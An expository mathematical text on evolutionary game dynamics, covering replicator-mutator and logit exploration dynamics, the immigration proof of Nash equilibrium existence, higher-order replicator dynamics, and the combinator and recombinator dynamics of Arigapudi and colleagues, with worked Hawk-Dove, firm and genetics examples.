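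At 37% Hawks, a Hawk earns 3.52 and a Dove 3.63, so selection lowers the Hawk share by 0.026 per unit of time. Mutation turns 0.063 of the population from Doves into Hawks and 0.037 from Hawks into Doves, which raises the Hawk share by 0.026. The state is stationary because the effects of selection and mutation cancel. For small m the stationary share is about 1/3 + m/2, and as m grows it approaches one half. Between 33.3% and 37.0% Hawks, a Hawk earns less than a Dove but the Hawk share still rises, so the dynamic is not payoff monotone.

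The general model is the replicator-mutator equation. If a parent using strategy j has offspring using strategy i with probability q_ji, then

dx_i/dt = x_1 u_1 q_1i + ... + x_n u_n q_ni − x_i ū.

*On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (2023) lists applications of these dynamics to language change, social networks and population genetics. *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games* (2019) notes that a stationary state of this equation need not be a Nash equilibrium state.

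Mutants here arrive in proportion to births, so the inflow depends on payoffs. If 1% of Dove offspring are Hawks, an all-Dove population gains Hawks at rate 0.04, and adding 10 to every payoff raises that to 0.14. A constant added to all payoffs is therefore no longer harmless. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, remove the dependence by letting the background payoff grow without limit while the mutation probability shrinks, so that their product stays at M. They also assume that the chance of mutating to a strategy depends only on the target. The result is

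dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū) + M(c_i − x_i),

where the c_i are positive and add up to one. Each agent in effect redraws its strategy at rate M and gets i with probability c_i. In Hawk-Dove with c_i = 1/2, half of the redraws return the strategy the agent already had, so switching at rate m corresponds to M = 2m.

### The balance between selection and inflow

Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for x_i gives

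x_i = M c_i / (M + ū − u_i).

A strategy that earns more than the average therefore ends up more common than mutation alone would make it, and one that earns less ends up rarer. If all the c_i are equal, strategies with higher payoffs have larger shares at the stationary state, even though all growth rates there are zero.

The formula also shows why inflow keeps bad strategies in the population. A strategy that earns δ less than the average holds a share of M c_i/(M + δ), however long selection acts against it. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defection strictly dominates, but about 8.4% of the population cooperates at the stationary state when m = 0.1, and about 1% when m = 0.01.

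The equation still has replicator form if we define effective fitness as F_i = u_i + M c_i/x_i. At 37% Hawks, both types have an effective fitness of 3.79, so this state also meets the equal-fitness condition. But with this fitness, as with the earlier F_i = 1/x_i, a strategy can enter from a share of zero, so a state with absent strategies may not be stationary even if all the strategies in use have equal fitness.

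Strict equilibria survive weak mutation in a slightly blurred form. In the earlier game between drivers who keep left or right, let x be the share keeping left. Then

dx/dt = (2x − 1)(x(1 − x) − m).

With m = 0.1, the states with 88.7% and 11.3% keeping left are stable, and the even split is unstable. As m rises, the two stable states move towards each other, and at m = 1/4 they merge with the even split. From then on the even split is stable, and the population no longer settles on a convention. Bauer and colleagues prove more generally that there is a single stationary state above some mutation rate, and that this state is asymptotically stable and moves towards c as M grows.

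### Fading scores and the logit rule

Exploration can also come from the way an agent learns. In a model by Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, a player keeps a score y_i for every strategy. The score rises with the strategy's payoff and fades at rate T:

dy_i/dt = u_i − T y_i.

A payoff from t units of time ago counts with weight e^(−Tt). The player follows the logit rule, choosing strategy i with probability x_i = e^(y_i)/Z, where y_i is the strategy's score and Z is the sum of all the e^(y_j), so even a strategy with a low score gets some use.

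To find how the shares move, take logarithms: ln x_i = y_i − ln Z. The rate of change of ln Z is the average of the dy_j/dt, weighted by the shares, so the growth rate of x_i is dy_i/dt minus the average of the dy_j/dt. Since y_i = ln x_i + ln Z, each dy_i/dt equals u_i − T ln x_i − T ln Z. The last term is the same for all strategies and cancels, which leaves

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄), with F_i = u_i − T ln x_i.

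When T = 0, the scores never fade and this is the replicator equation. When T > 0, the term −T ln x_i raises the growth rate of rare strategies. A state with all strategies in use is then stationary exactly when u_i − T ln x_i is the same for all of them, or equivalently when x_i is proportional to e^(u_i/T). Such a state is a logit equilibrium with noise level T.

In Hawk-Dove the condition is ln(h/(1 − h)) = (1 − 3h)/T, which gives h ≈ 0.429 when T = 1. A Hawk then earns 3.28 and a Dove 3.57, and adding their rarity bonuses of 0.85 and 0.56 brings both totals to 4.13.

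| Perturbation | Stationary share of Hawks | Payoff of a Hawk | Payoff of a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.333 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| exploration, T = 0.1 | 0.353 | 3.59 | 3.65 |
| mutation, m = 0.1 | 0.370 | 3.52 | 3.63 |
| exploration, T = 1 | 0.429 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| exploration, T = 10 | 0.488 | 3.05 | 3.51 |

Mutation and exploration affect absent strategies differently. Under exploration, as under logarithmic fitness, a share of exactly zero stays at zero in the equation for the shares, so the all-Dove state is still stationary. But players with finite scores always give every strategy a positive share, and Coucheney and colleagues prove that populations with all strategies in use stay away from the boundary. In Hawk-Dove, once the initial scores have faded, ln(h/(1 − h)) lies between −2/T and 1/T, because a Hawk earns at most 2 less and at most 1 more than a Dove. For T = 1,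 the Hawk share therefore stays between 12% and 73%. With the same T, Hawks who start at one in a million reach one in a hundred after about one unit of time, compared with a little over nine under the replicator equation.

Near an equal mixture of all strategies, uniform mutation pulls deviations back at rate M to first order, and exploration does so at rate T. The drivers' even split therefore becomes stable at T = 1/2, just as it does at M = 1/2. In a two-player game that Coucheney and colleagues plot, a single stable logit equilibrium splits into two as T falls below about 0.935, and the two approach the game's strict Nash equilibria as T goes to zero.

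If both players in a match always receive the same payoff, as with the drivers, the average payoff no longer has to rise. Half the average payoff plus T times the entropy of the state, −(x_1 ln x_1 + ... + x_n ln x_n), rises instead, at a rate equal to the variance of the F_i. Coucheney and colleagues prove a version of this for separate players and use it to show that play converges to logit equilibria in such games.

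If T is negative, old payoffs gain weight over time instead of losing it, and the asymptotically stable states are exactly the pure ones, whatever the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = −1, a population that starts with more than about 87% cooperators ends up with only cooperators, because the cooperators' initial lead in scores compounds faster than the defectors' payoff advantage can reduce it.

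The score rule is also a continuous-time version of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Coucheney and colleagues credit this link to Leslie and Collins and to Tuyls and co-authors. In their own discrete algorithm, a positive T makes learning more robust to noisy or outdated observations, but the equilibrium is then only approximate.

### The immigration proof

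A perturbation that is about to vanish is useful for a different purpose. Hofbauer and Sigmund use one to prove that every game has a Nash equilibrium state. They add a constant immigration ε > 0 of each of the n strategies and subtract the same total in proportion to the shares:

dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū − nε) + ε.

This is the equation of Bauer and colleagues with M = nε and c_i = 1/n. The proof has three steps.

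1. Wherever a strategy is absent, its share rises at rate ε, so the motion on the boundary points inwards. By a variant of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous motion that never leaves the set of population states has a stationary state z(ε) in it. All shares are positive there.
2. Dividing by the share z_i(ε) gives u_i − ū = nε − ε/z_i(ε). So no strategy earns more than the average by as much as nε.
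3. Let ε shrink to zero. The set of states is closed and bounded, so some sequence of the z(ε) converges to a state z. By continuity, no strategy earns more than the average at z, which makes z a Nash equilibrium state.

The replicator equation alone is not enough, because every pure state is stationary under it. In Hawk-Dove, the stationary solution that is all Doves at ε = 0 has a negative Hawk share once the mutation rate ε is positive. A negative share is impossible, so this solution is excluded before taking the limit as ε goes to 0.

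With a small change, the argument shows that the number of Nash equilibrium states is odd if all of them are regular, meaning that the linear approximation of the replicator equation has no zero eigenvalue at any of them. The drivers' game has three. The game with Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois has only two, the Hawk-Dove mixture and the all-Bourgeois state. The mixture is not regular, because a Bourgeois earns the same there as a Hawk or a Dove. If finding out who the owner is lowers a Bourgeois's payoff by 0.03, this tie breaks and the game has three equilibrium states. If a Bourgeois gets a small bonus instead, the game has one.

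### Which Nash equilibria are limits of vanishing mutation

The immigration proof shows that a Nash equilibrium state exists but doesn't identify a particular one. Bauer and colleagues asked which Nash equilibrium states can be reached as M goes to zero, and whether the answer depends on the mutation weights c_i. Their model has several populations, and individuals interact only with members of other populations.

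A regular Nash equilibrium is a limit for every choice of weights, but an irregular one may be a limit for only some weights. In one game from Bauer and colleagues, the row player has three strategies, and the second and third always earn the same. At every Nash equilibrium the first has probability 1/2, and the second and third can split the other half in any way. Selection never changes the ratio of the second strategy to the third, so even the weakest mutation determines it. In the limit the ratio equals c_2/c_3, so no single equilibrium is the limit for all weights. Bauer and colleagues prove that there is always a connected set of equilibria that contains a limit for every choice of weights. If the number of equilibria is finite, this set is a single point.

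Some Nash equilibria are not limits of stationary states. Under uniform mutation, the Hawk-Dove mixture in the single-population game with Bourgeois is an example. Near this mixture, a few Bourgeois earn slightly more than the mean of a Hawk's and a Dove's payoff, and mutation adds more of them. Selection and mutation therefore both raise the Bourgeois share relative to the other two types, so no stationary state can exist nearby. Stationary states do exist for every M, and their limits are Nash equilibrium states, so they must all approach the all-Bourgeois state.

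An equilibrium can be a limit and still be unreachable. The drivers' even split is stationary for every m but unstable for small m. Bauer and colleagues call a limit attracting if the nearby stationary states are asymptotically stable for all small M and all weights. Mutation lowers the real part of every eigenvalue by M, so a positive real part stays positive when M is small enough. Strict equilibria are attracting, and so is the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Its eigenvalues have real part zero, so any positive M turns the closed loops around it into inward spirals.

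Mutation can pull the population toward the equal mixture very slowly. In standard rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, one loop near this mixture takes about 11 units of time. With M = 0.001, a small deviation from the mixture takes about 690 units, or 64 loops, to halve. Bauer and colleagues warn that field data on such a population could look periodic when the population is settling down.

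### Agents with more memory

Mutation and exploration stabilise some states by moving them away from Nash equilibrium. Another approach leaves the stationary states where they are and gives agents more memory. Under the replicator equation, an agent scores each strategy by the running total of its payoffs. A higher-order dynamic adds variables, such as a record of recent payoffs from which the agent can judge a trend.

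For example, let q_i be a fading average of past payoffs, with dq_i/dt = u_i − q_i, and let the score rise at the rate

u_i + γ(u_i − q_i).

If γ is positive, the agent extrapolates, so a payoff above its recent average counts for more. When payoffs settle, q_i converges to u_i and the extra term disappears, so a state with all strategies in use is still stationary only if all payoffs are equal. In standard rock-paper-scissors with γ = 1, the closed loops near the equal mixture become spirals that shrink at rate 1/2.

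Some forms of memory do not stabilize mixed equilibria. In Laraki and Mertikopoulos's *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012), payoffs drive the acceleration of the scores instead of their speed, and weakly dominated strategies die out as a result. In the earlier example, where A earns more than B only against the vanishing strategy C, the early payoff gap starts the logarithm of x_A/x_B growing, and the growth continues after C has gone. But no state with all strategies in use can attract an open set of starting states.

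*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) determines how far such memory can stabilize the dynamics. In its model, the score is the running total of payoffs plus the output of a filter. The filter can be any linear one that responds to payoffs with some delay and in which the effect of past payoffs eventually fades. The rule with γ is one case. Like the replicator equation, these dynamics have Nash stationarity among states with all strategies in use.

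Their main negative result concerns an isolated Nash equilibrium state, with all strategies in use, at which the replicator equation has a positive real eigenvalue λ. No filter of this kind can make such a state asymptotically stable. To see why, suppose that a small deviation grows like e^(st). It changes payoffs in proportion, the running total multiplies that change by 1/s, and the filter multiplies it by some number g(s). The deviation sustains itself if

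λ(1/s + g(s)) = 1.

As s approaches zero, 1/s grows without bound while g(s) stays finite, because the filter's memory of past inputs fades. As s grows, both go to zero. The left side therefore equals 1 at some positive s, and the deviation grows at that rate.

One of their examples has payoff rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2), with the equal mixture as an equilibrium. When a few agents move from the second strategy to the first, the first earns more and the second less, so the deviation grows at rate λ = 1. Extrapolating trends with γ = 1 raises the rate to 1.62. Strongly resisting trends, with γ = −10, lowers the rate to 0.10, but the deviation still grows. By the same theorem, the drivers' even split can't be stabilised.

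Filters can also make equilibria unstable. A filter is passive if, when its input oscillates, its output never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. Abdelraouf and colleagues had already shown that strictly passive filters stabilise isolated mixed equilibria in contractive games, a class that includes good rock-paper-scissors. They now prove that for any filter that is not passive, some strictly contractive game with three or more strategies has an equilibrium that the filter makes unstable. Their example passes payoffs through two delays in a row in a rock-paper-scissors game where, after column shifts, a win earns about 2.89 and a loss −2.44. The population spirals in to the equal mixture under the plain replicator equation but moves away from that mixture when the filter is added.

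The limit disappears if we give up Nash stationarity. The exponential replicator dynamic replaces the running total with a fading score, dz_i/dt = −a z_i + k u_i, and uses logit choice. Up to a factor k in speed, this is the exploration dynamic with T = a/k. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that in every game with smooth payoffs, some choice of a and k gives an asymptotically stable logit equilibrium. Forgetting adds −a to every eigenvalue while payoffs contribute in proportion to k, so a large enough a/k always makes the equilibrium stable. In the example above, any T above 1 stabilises the equal mixture. That state is still a Nash equilibrium, but no other Nash equilibrium with all strategies in use can remain stationary under fading scores.

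At a logit equilibrium, no strategy earns more than T ln n above the average, so a small T keeps the state close to Nash, but the proof of stability needs a large T. In Hawk-Dove with T = 1, the bound is 0.69, and Doves earn only 0.12 more than the average.

The negative result depends on the filter gradually losing the influence of past inputs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025) studies separate players and allows internal variables that would not settle by themselves. For each regular equilibrium of a finite game at which every player uses all strategies, some higher-order replicator dynamic of this kind stabilises the equilibrium, and continues to do so after small changes in the payoffs. Stabilising some equilibria requires such unstable variables. However, a player with them can fail to settle on the best strategy even when payoffs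 are constant.

No single design works for all games, either. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of four-player games with the same payoff matrices and mixed equilibrium that differ only in who plays against whom. Changing the opponents flips the sign of a determinant that must be positive for stability, so any dynamic that stabilises the equilibrium exponentially in one game fails to do so in the other.

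## Copying traits from several agents: the combinator and recombinator dynamics

A population of Hawks and Doves can produce Bourgeois without mutation if newcomers copy how to behave as an owner from one agent and how to behave as an intruder from another. If all newcomers copy this way in the stationary mixture of one third Hawks and two thirds Doves, two in nine copy a Hawk as an owner and a Dove as an intruder, which makes them Bourgeois. Another two in nine become Anti-Bourgeois, who fight only as intruders. The mixture is then no longer stationary, although Hawks and Doves earn the same.

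In a paper forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, Arigapudi and colleagues study this kind of copying in general. They call each component of a strategy a trait and each set of alternative traits a dimension. One of their examples is a new company that copies its corporate governance from one firm and its brand management from another. They also cite experiments by Ayala Arad, Ariel Rubinstein and Stefan Penczynski, in which people playing games with many strategies reasoned about each dimension separately.

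### Trait shares, trait payoffs and the two equations

With two dimensions, a strategy is a pair (i, j), where trait i comes from the first dimension and trait j from the second. Every pair is a possible strategy. Let x_ij be the share of the population using (i, j), and u_ij the expected payoff of (i, j) in the current population.

The trait share X_i is the share of agents who have trait i, whatever their other trait. The trait payoff U_i is the average payoff of those agents:

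U_i = (sum over j of x_ij u_ij)/X_i.

An agent's whole payoff counts towards each of its two traits, as when a newcomer can see how well a firm is doing but not which of its practices is responsible.

As in the copying version of the replicator equation, agents leave at rate one and newcomers replace them. In the combinator dynamic, a newcomer picks a separate agent for each dimension, with probability proportional to that agent's payoff, and copies one trait from each. It takes trait i with probability X_i U_i/ū, so

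dx_ij/dt = (X_i U_i/ū)(X_j U_j/ū) − x_ij.

In the recombinator dynamic, only a fraction r of newcomers combine traits. The others copy one agent's whole strategy:

dx_ij/dt = (1 − r) x_ij u_ij/ū + r (X_i U_i/ū)(X_j U_j/ū) − x_ij.

Here r is the recombination rate. At r = 0 this is the replicator equation divided by the average payoff, and at r = 1 it is the combinator equation. With more than two dimensions, the product has one factor per dimension. All payoffs must be positive.

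An absent trait stays absent because nobody can copy it, but an absent strategy appears immediately if r is positive and all its traits are in use.

### A better strategy that cannot spread

In Arigapudi and colleagues' first example, each firm has old or new marketing and an old or new product design. A firm's payoff depends only on its own strategy.

| | Old design | New design |
| --- | --- | --- |
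| Old marketing | 5 | 1 |
| New marketing | 1 | 6 |

A firm with both new traits earns 6 and a firm with both old traits earns 5, so the new strategy strictly dominates the old one. Under the replicator equation it takes over from any starting share above zero.

Now suppose that r = 1 and that 1% of firms have both new traits, while the others have both old ones. The average payoff is 5.01. A newcomer adopts the new marketing with probability 0.01 × 6/5.01, or about 1.2%, and the new design with the same probability, so it adopts both with a probability of only 0.014%. Firms with both new traits leave at the rate of 1% of the population per unit of time. Their growth rate is −0.99 and that of the old firms is −0.01. The dynamic is not payoff monotone, because the strategy with the higher payoff shrinks much faster.

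The new marketing gains share at first because the firms that have it earn 6. But most newcomers who adopt it combine it with the old design and earn 1. After about 0.2 units of time, the average payoff of firms with the new marketing has fallen to that of the population. By then the new marketing's share has risen from 1% to about 1.02%, and it then falls to zero.

For other values of r, firms with both new traits can multiply only through newcomers who copy them whole, as long as they are rare. Their growth rate is then about

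(1 − r) · 6/5 − 1 = (1 − 6r)/5.

They spread if r is below 1/6 and die out if it is above. So when r exceeds 1/6, the population in which every firm has both old traits is asymptotically stable, although its strategy is strictly dominated. The population with both new traits is asymptotically stable for every r. At r = 1, Arigapudi and colleagues calculate that about 40% of possible states, by volume, lead to the old strategy and 60% to the new one.

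The threshold depends on the level of payoffs as well as on their differences. Adding a constant C to every payoff lowers the threshold from 1/6 to 1/(6 + C), because copying depends on the ratio of payoffs, which the constant brings closer to one. With C = 94, recombination by one newcomer in a hundred is enough to block the better strategy.

Recombination can also protect a better outcome. In the 2023 version of the paper, Arigapudi and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player first promises to cooperate. A simple promise is legally enforceable, while an ambiguous promise is not and costs 5 to make. Two players who promise simply and cooperate earn 15 each. If one of them instead promises ambiguously and defects, the defector earns 16 and the cooperator earns 6. Two ambiguous defectors earn 7 each. Against any opponent, the ambiguous defector earns 1 more than the simple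 cooperator.

But a defector who has made a simple promise, or a cooperator who has made an ambiguous one, earns only 10 among simple cooperators. So an ambiguous defector's traits do badly when they spread separately. The cooperative population is asymptotically stable if 15 > 16(1 − r), that is, if r is above 1/16. In this game, the dominated strategy leads to an average payoff of 15 instead of 7.

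### Ordering strategies and ordering traits

Dividing the recombinator equation by x_ij gives the growth rate of a strategy in use:

(dx_ij/dt)/x_ij = F_ij − 1, where

F_ij = (1 − r) u_ij/ū + r · (X_i X_j/x_ij) · (U_i/ū)(U_j/ū).

Arigapudi and colleagues call F_ij the r-utility of the strategy. Of two strategies in use, the one with the higher r-utility has the higher growth rate. This is nearly true by definition, since the r-utility is the growth rate plus one, and every dynamic has such a measure. The formula is still informative because it separates the influences on the growth rate. One is the strategy's payoff relative to the average, which matters less as r rises. Another is the ratio X_i X_j/x_ij, which divides the frequency the combination would have if agents drew their traits independently by its actual frequency. Recombination favors combinations that are rarer than they would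 be by chance and disfavors those that are more common.

The growth of traits follows a simpler rule. Add up the recombinator equation over all strategies that contain trait i. Newcomers who copy whole strategies contribute (1 − r)X_i U_i/ū. Newcomers who combine traits contribute r·X_i U_i/ū, because whichever trait i they take, they must also take some trait from the other dimension, and those probabilities add up to one. The two contributions together give

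dX_i/dt = X_i (U_i − ū)/ū.

For every r, the trait shares thus obey the replicator equation with its right-hand side divided by the average payoff and trait payoffs in place of strategy payoffs. Of any two traits in use, the one with the higher payoff grows at the higher rate. Arigapudi and colleagues prove this ordering for traits of the same dimension.

The recombination rate does not appear in the trait equation, but it affects trait payoffs by changing which traits occur together. The new marketing earned 6 while every firm that had it also had the new design, but close to 1 once most of those firms had the old design. The trait shares alone are therefore not enough to predict how they will change.

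### When a state is stationary

If r is positive, a state is stationary if and only if both of the following conditions hold:

1. Every trait in use earns the average payoff: U_i = ū.
2. Every strategy in use satisfies (1 − r) u_ij/ū + r X_i X_j/x_ij = 1.

Suppose first that the state is stationary. Then no trait share changes, so the trait equation gives U_i = ū for every trait in use. The factors U_i/ū and U_j/ū therefore equal one, and the r-utility reduces to the left side of condition 2. That side must equal one because every strategy in use has a growth rate of zero.

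Conversely, the two conditions together make every r-utility on the support equal to one, so no strategy in use gains or loses share. An absent strategy cannot lose share, and all the changes add up to zero, so no absent strategy gains share either. The state is therefore stationary.

At r = 1, condition 2 reduces to x_ij = X_i X_j. Traits must be statistically independent, so that a firm's marketing tells us nothing about its design. For smaller r, solving condition 2 for the share gives

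x_ij = r ū X_i X_j / (ū − (1 − r) u_ij).

Strategies that earn more than the average are more common than they would be if traits were independent, and those that earn less are rarer. The formula is the same as the one for the balance between selection and mutation, with mutation rate M = rū/(1 − r) and weight X_i X_j for strategy (i, j). At a stationary state, recombination therefore acts like mutation in which agents redraw all their traits at random from the population.

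The game with owners and intruders shows the effect of condition 2 on its own. With all four strategies available, the replicator equation has a line of stationary states, at which a third of agents fight as owners and a third fight as intruders. All payoffs are equal at these states, so condition 2 requires the two traits to be independent whenever r is positive, however small. Only one point on the line satisfies this, with one ninth of the population Hawks, four ninths Doves, and two ninths each Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois.

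Equal payoffs are the exception, however. At r = 1, the example with old and new traits has a stationary state in which 4/9 of firms have the new marketing and 4/9 have the new design, independently of each other. Each trait earns 29/9, or about 3.22, but the four strategies earn 5, 1, 1 and 6. This state is unstable. If both new traits are slightly more common than 4/9, their gap from 4/9 grows at the rate 20/29, or about 0.69.

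The game with promises has a stationary state at r = 0.5 in which 38.4% of players promise simply and cooperate, 23.9% promise ambiguously and defect, and 18.8% use each of the other two combinations. Every trait earns about 11.2 on average. The simple cooperators have a relative payoff of 1.15 and a ratio X_i X_j/x_ij of 0.85, which average to one, as condition 2 requires. The ambiguous defectors are less common than the simple cooperators, even though they earn 13.8, which is one more.

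### Strategies that earn different payoffs at a stable state

In Arigapudi and colleagues' second example, firms again choose a marketing trait and a design trait, each either 0 or 1. A firm earns five times the share of firms whose marketing differs from its own, plus five times the share whose design differs. It earns another 3 if its own two traits match, or 1 if they do not.

Under the replicator equation, the population converges to a state in which half the firms have marketing 0 with design 0 and the other half have marketing 1 with design 1. Each earns 8, and a firm with mismatched traits would earn 6.

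At r = 1, the only stationary state with all four strategies in use has a quarter of firms using each. The matched strategies still earn 8 and the mismatched ones 6. But half the firms with any given trait are matched and half are not, so firms with that trait earn 7 on average. A newcomer who judges marketing and design separately therefore has no reason to prefer either alternative for either trait.

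This state is asymptotically stable. If the matched strategies are slightly more common than independence implies, the excess decays at rate 1, because every newcomer draws its traits separately. If the trait shares move away from one half, the more common trait earns less, so the deviations shrink at a rate of at least 3/14, or about 0.21.

For a value of r between 0 and 1, the symmetry of the game suggests a state in which each matched strategy has a share of 1/4 + q and each mismatched one a share of 1/4 − q. All trait shares are then one half, all traits earn the same, and the average payoff is 7 + 4q. Condition 2 becomes

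8(1 − r)/(7 + 4q) + r/(1 + 4q) = 1,

and its solution is

q = (√(49r² − 4r + 4) − 7r)/8.

| Recombination rate r | Firms with matched traits | Firms with mismatched traits | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 17% | 7.66 |
| 0.25 | 68% | 32% | 7.36 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% | 7.14 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 7 |

Even when only one newcomer in ten combines traits, one firm in six is mismatched. Recombination lowers the average payoff at every value of r, but it never creates a difference between the traits that selection could act on.

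Arigapudi and colleagues use this example to explain why some firms remain less productive than others for many years. They cite a field experiment by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors in Indian textile plants, where better management practices could raise productivity substantially but spread slowly. The example shows that poorly matched practices can persist even if firms always copy successful ones. But Arigapudi and colleagues do not estimate r for real firms or test recombination against other explanations, such as differences in managers' ability.

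### Why equal r-utility is not enough

The June 2026 version of the paper also gives a shorter characterisation, in one corollary for the combinator dynamic and another for the recombinator dynamic. Under this characterisation, a state is stationary if and only if all the strategies in use have the same r-utility. This is false as stated, and the second example is a counterexample.

Take the state in which half the firms have marketing 0 with design 0 and half have marketing 1 with design 1. Every firm earns 8, every trait in use has a share of one half and a payoff of 8, and the average payoff is 8. The r-utility of each strategy in use is therefore

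(1 − r) · 1 + r · (1/2 · 1/2)/(1/2) = 1 − r/2.

The two r-utilities are equal, but newcomers who combine traits adopt each mismatched strategy with probability r/4. Unless r is zero, each matched strategy therefore shrinks at the rate r/2. Arigapudi and colleagues say in their discussion of related work that this state is not stationary under the combinator dynamic.

The proof of the corollary goes directly from equal growth rates to growth rates of zero. This step is valid for the replicator equation because the growth rates of the strategies in use always average zero. It fails if absent strategies can gain users at the expense of those in use.

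Requiring the common value to be 1, as Arigapudi and colleagues do in the 2023 version, repairs the statement. So does requiring the support to contain every combination of the traits in use. Recombination then cannot introduce an absent strategy, so the growth rates average zero, and if they are equal, they must all be zero. The characterisation by trait payoffs and condition 2 needs no repair, since condition 2 already requires the value 1.

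The half-and-half state shows how the dynamic differs from a static concept, the multi-dimensional equilibrium of Arad and Rubinstein, in which no player can gain by changing a single trait. The state is such an equilibrium, because a matched firm that changed one trait would earn 6 instead of 8. But the equilibrium condition does not restrict how often traits occur together, so it allows this state even though even a few newcomers who combine traits would keep the state from persisting.

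### Conditions for stability

The stability test for the replicator equation compares payoffs within the support and then checks the absent strategies. Arigapudi and colleagues prove a version for the recombinator dynamic. A stationary state is asymptotically stable if it meets three conditions:

- **Strategies in use.** Any small shift of agents between strategies in use lowers the r-utility of those that gain users relative to those that lose them. In matrix terms, the matrix of partial derivatives of the r-utilities is negative definite for changes that add up to zero.
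- **Absent strategies.** Each absent strategy earns less than ū/(1 − r).
- **Absent traits.** Each absent trait, if a few agents adopted it, would earn less than ū.

The bound for absent strategies is looser than the Nash condition because only a fraction 1 − r of a rare strategy's potential imitators copy all its traits. The others combine its traits with those of the rest of the population.

For a state in which everyone uses the same strategy to be asymptotically stable, that strategy must earn more than any strategy that differs from it in one trait, and more than 1 − r times the payoff of any other strategy. A strict Nash equilibrium state therefore remains asymptotically stable at every recombination rate r.

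Arigapudi and colleagues also state that a stable state must meet weak versions of these conditions, with "at most" in place of "less than", but this is not true in general for the strategies in use. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors game with unequal winning payoffs, the mixture of all three strategies is asymptotically stable although the payoff matrix is not negative definite. One can add a constant to every payoff to make them all positive, then add a second dimension with a single trait that everyone has. Copying that trait changes nothing, so the recombinator dynamic is the same as the replicator dynamic at every r, and the mixture is stable although it fails the condition. A state that fails this test needs a direct calculation of the eigenvalues, such as the one that gave the growth rate of 20/29 above.

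The payoff of an absent trait depends on the traits with which its first users combine it. Suppose that a few agents adopt a new trait i, and let η_j be the proportion of them who combine it with trait j. Arigapudi and colleagues show that these proportions settle at the only solution of

η_j = (1 − r) η_j u_ij/U + r X_j, with U = (sum over j of η_j u_ij).

Newcomers who copy both traits from a user of i favour the combinations that earn the most. Newcomers who copy only trait i take the other trait from the population at large. The payoff U of the new trait depends on the balance between these two groups, and the trait spreads if U exceeds ū. The equation also implies that U is greater than (1 − r)u_ij for every partner j in use. So if an absent trait earns less than the average, any strategy that adds only this trait passes the test for absent strategies. That test matters only for strategies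 that add two or more absent traits.

### Specialised and versatile traits

In Arigapudi and colleagues' third example, a firm chooses one of two market positions and one of three practices. One practice suits position 0, another suits position 1, and the third is versatile. The firm earns ten times the share of firms in the other position, plus 5 if its practice is specialised for its own position, 1 if its practice is specialised for the other position, or 4 if its practice is versatile.

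Suppose that all firms are versatile and that half are in each position, so that each earns 5 + 4 = 9. A specialised practice earns 10 in the right position and 6 in the wrong one. If a proportion η of its first users are in the right position, its average payoff is 6 + 4η. It spreads if η is above 3/4. The equation for the proportions is

η = (1 − r) · 10η/(6 + 4η) + r/2.

Setting η = 3/4 gives r = 1/4. At lower recombination rates, more than three quarters of the users are in the right position and the specialised practice spreads, while at higher rates it dies out.

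In the numerical calculations at r = 0.1, the versatile practice disappears. About 88% of firms have the practice that suits their position and earn 10, and 12% have the wrong one and earn 6, for an average of 9.54. As r rises, more firms end up with the wrong practice, and the average falls to 9 at r = 1/4. Above this rate the versatile practice takes over, because it earns 9 in either position. Recombination therefore lowers the average payoff here from 10 to 9, but no further.

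The 2023 version has a Hawk-Dove game with the same structure. Two bargainers divide 100. Two Doves get 50 each, a Hawk gets 70 from a Dove, and two Hawks get 10 each. Being emotional adds 2 to a Hawk's payoff and takes 4 from a Dove's, being rational does the reverse, and being versatile changes neither payoff. In a population of versatile players, half of them Hawks, everyone earns 40. An emotional Hawk would earn 42 there, and an emotional Dove 36. As a group, emotional players earn more than the population average if more than two thirds of them are Hawks, which requires r below 1/6.

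### Genes instead of traits

The model takes its name from genetics, where a locus (the position of a gene on a chromosome) corresponds to a dimension and an allele (a variant of a gene) corresponds to a trait. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, wrote that replicator equations do not describe recombination between several loci, and that sexually reproducing organisms are not strictly replicators. The trait equation is consistent with this. Allele shares follow an equation of replicator form, but an allele's payoff depends on the genes that accompany it, which the allele shares alone do not determine.

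Geneticists measure how often alleles occur together by the linkage disequilibrium. Suppose that there are two loci with two alleles each, and let x_1, x_2, x_3 and x_4 be the shares of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. The linkage disequilibrium is D = x_1 x_4 − x_2 x_3, and it is zero when the alleles are independent. Pontz, Hofbauer and Bürger (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the two-locus two-allele model with weak selection*, start from the standard model, which Richard Lewontin and Ken-Ichi Kojima derived. If all genotypes have the same fitness, the share of the combination 00 in the next generation is x_1 − rD. Since x_1 = pq + D, where p and q are the shares of the two alleles, this equals

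(1 − r) x_1 + r pq,

which is the inflow in the recombinator equation when all payoffs are equal.

The possible values of r differ, however, because an offspring has at most two parents. If it takes each gene from either parent with equal probability, both genes come from the same parent half the time, so r = 1/2. The combinator dynamic breaks up combinations more thoroughly than sexual reproduction does, because the two traits always come from agents picked independently. But r = 1/2 is still well above the thresholds of 1/6, 1/16 and 1/4 in the examples.

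The closest counterpart in *Making the most of potential* (Edhan, Hellman and Nehama, 2021) is the haploid model, in which each organism has one copy of each gene. An allele's share in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by the average fitness of the organisms that carry it and divided by the average fitness of the population. This is the trait equation for separate generations. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama prove that if fitness is constant, such a population converges to a single genotype, even when the loci are linked, meaning that their alleles tend to be inherited together.

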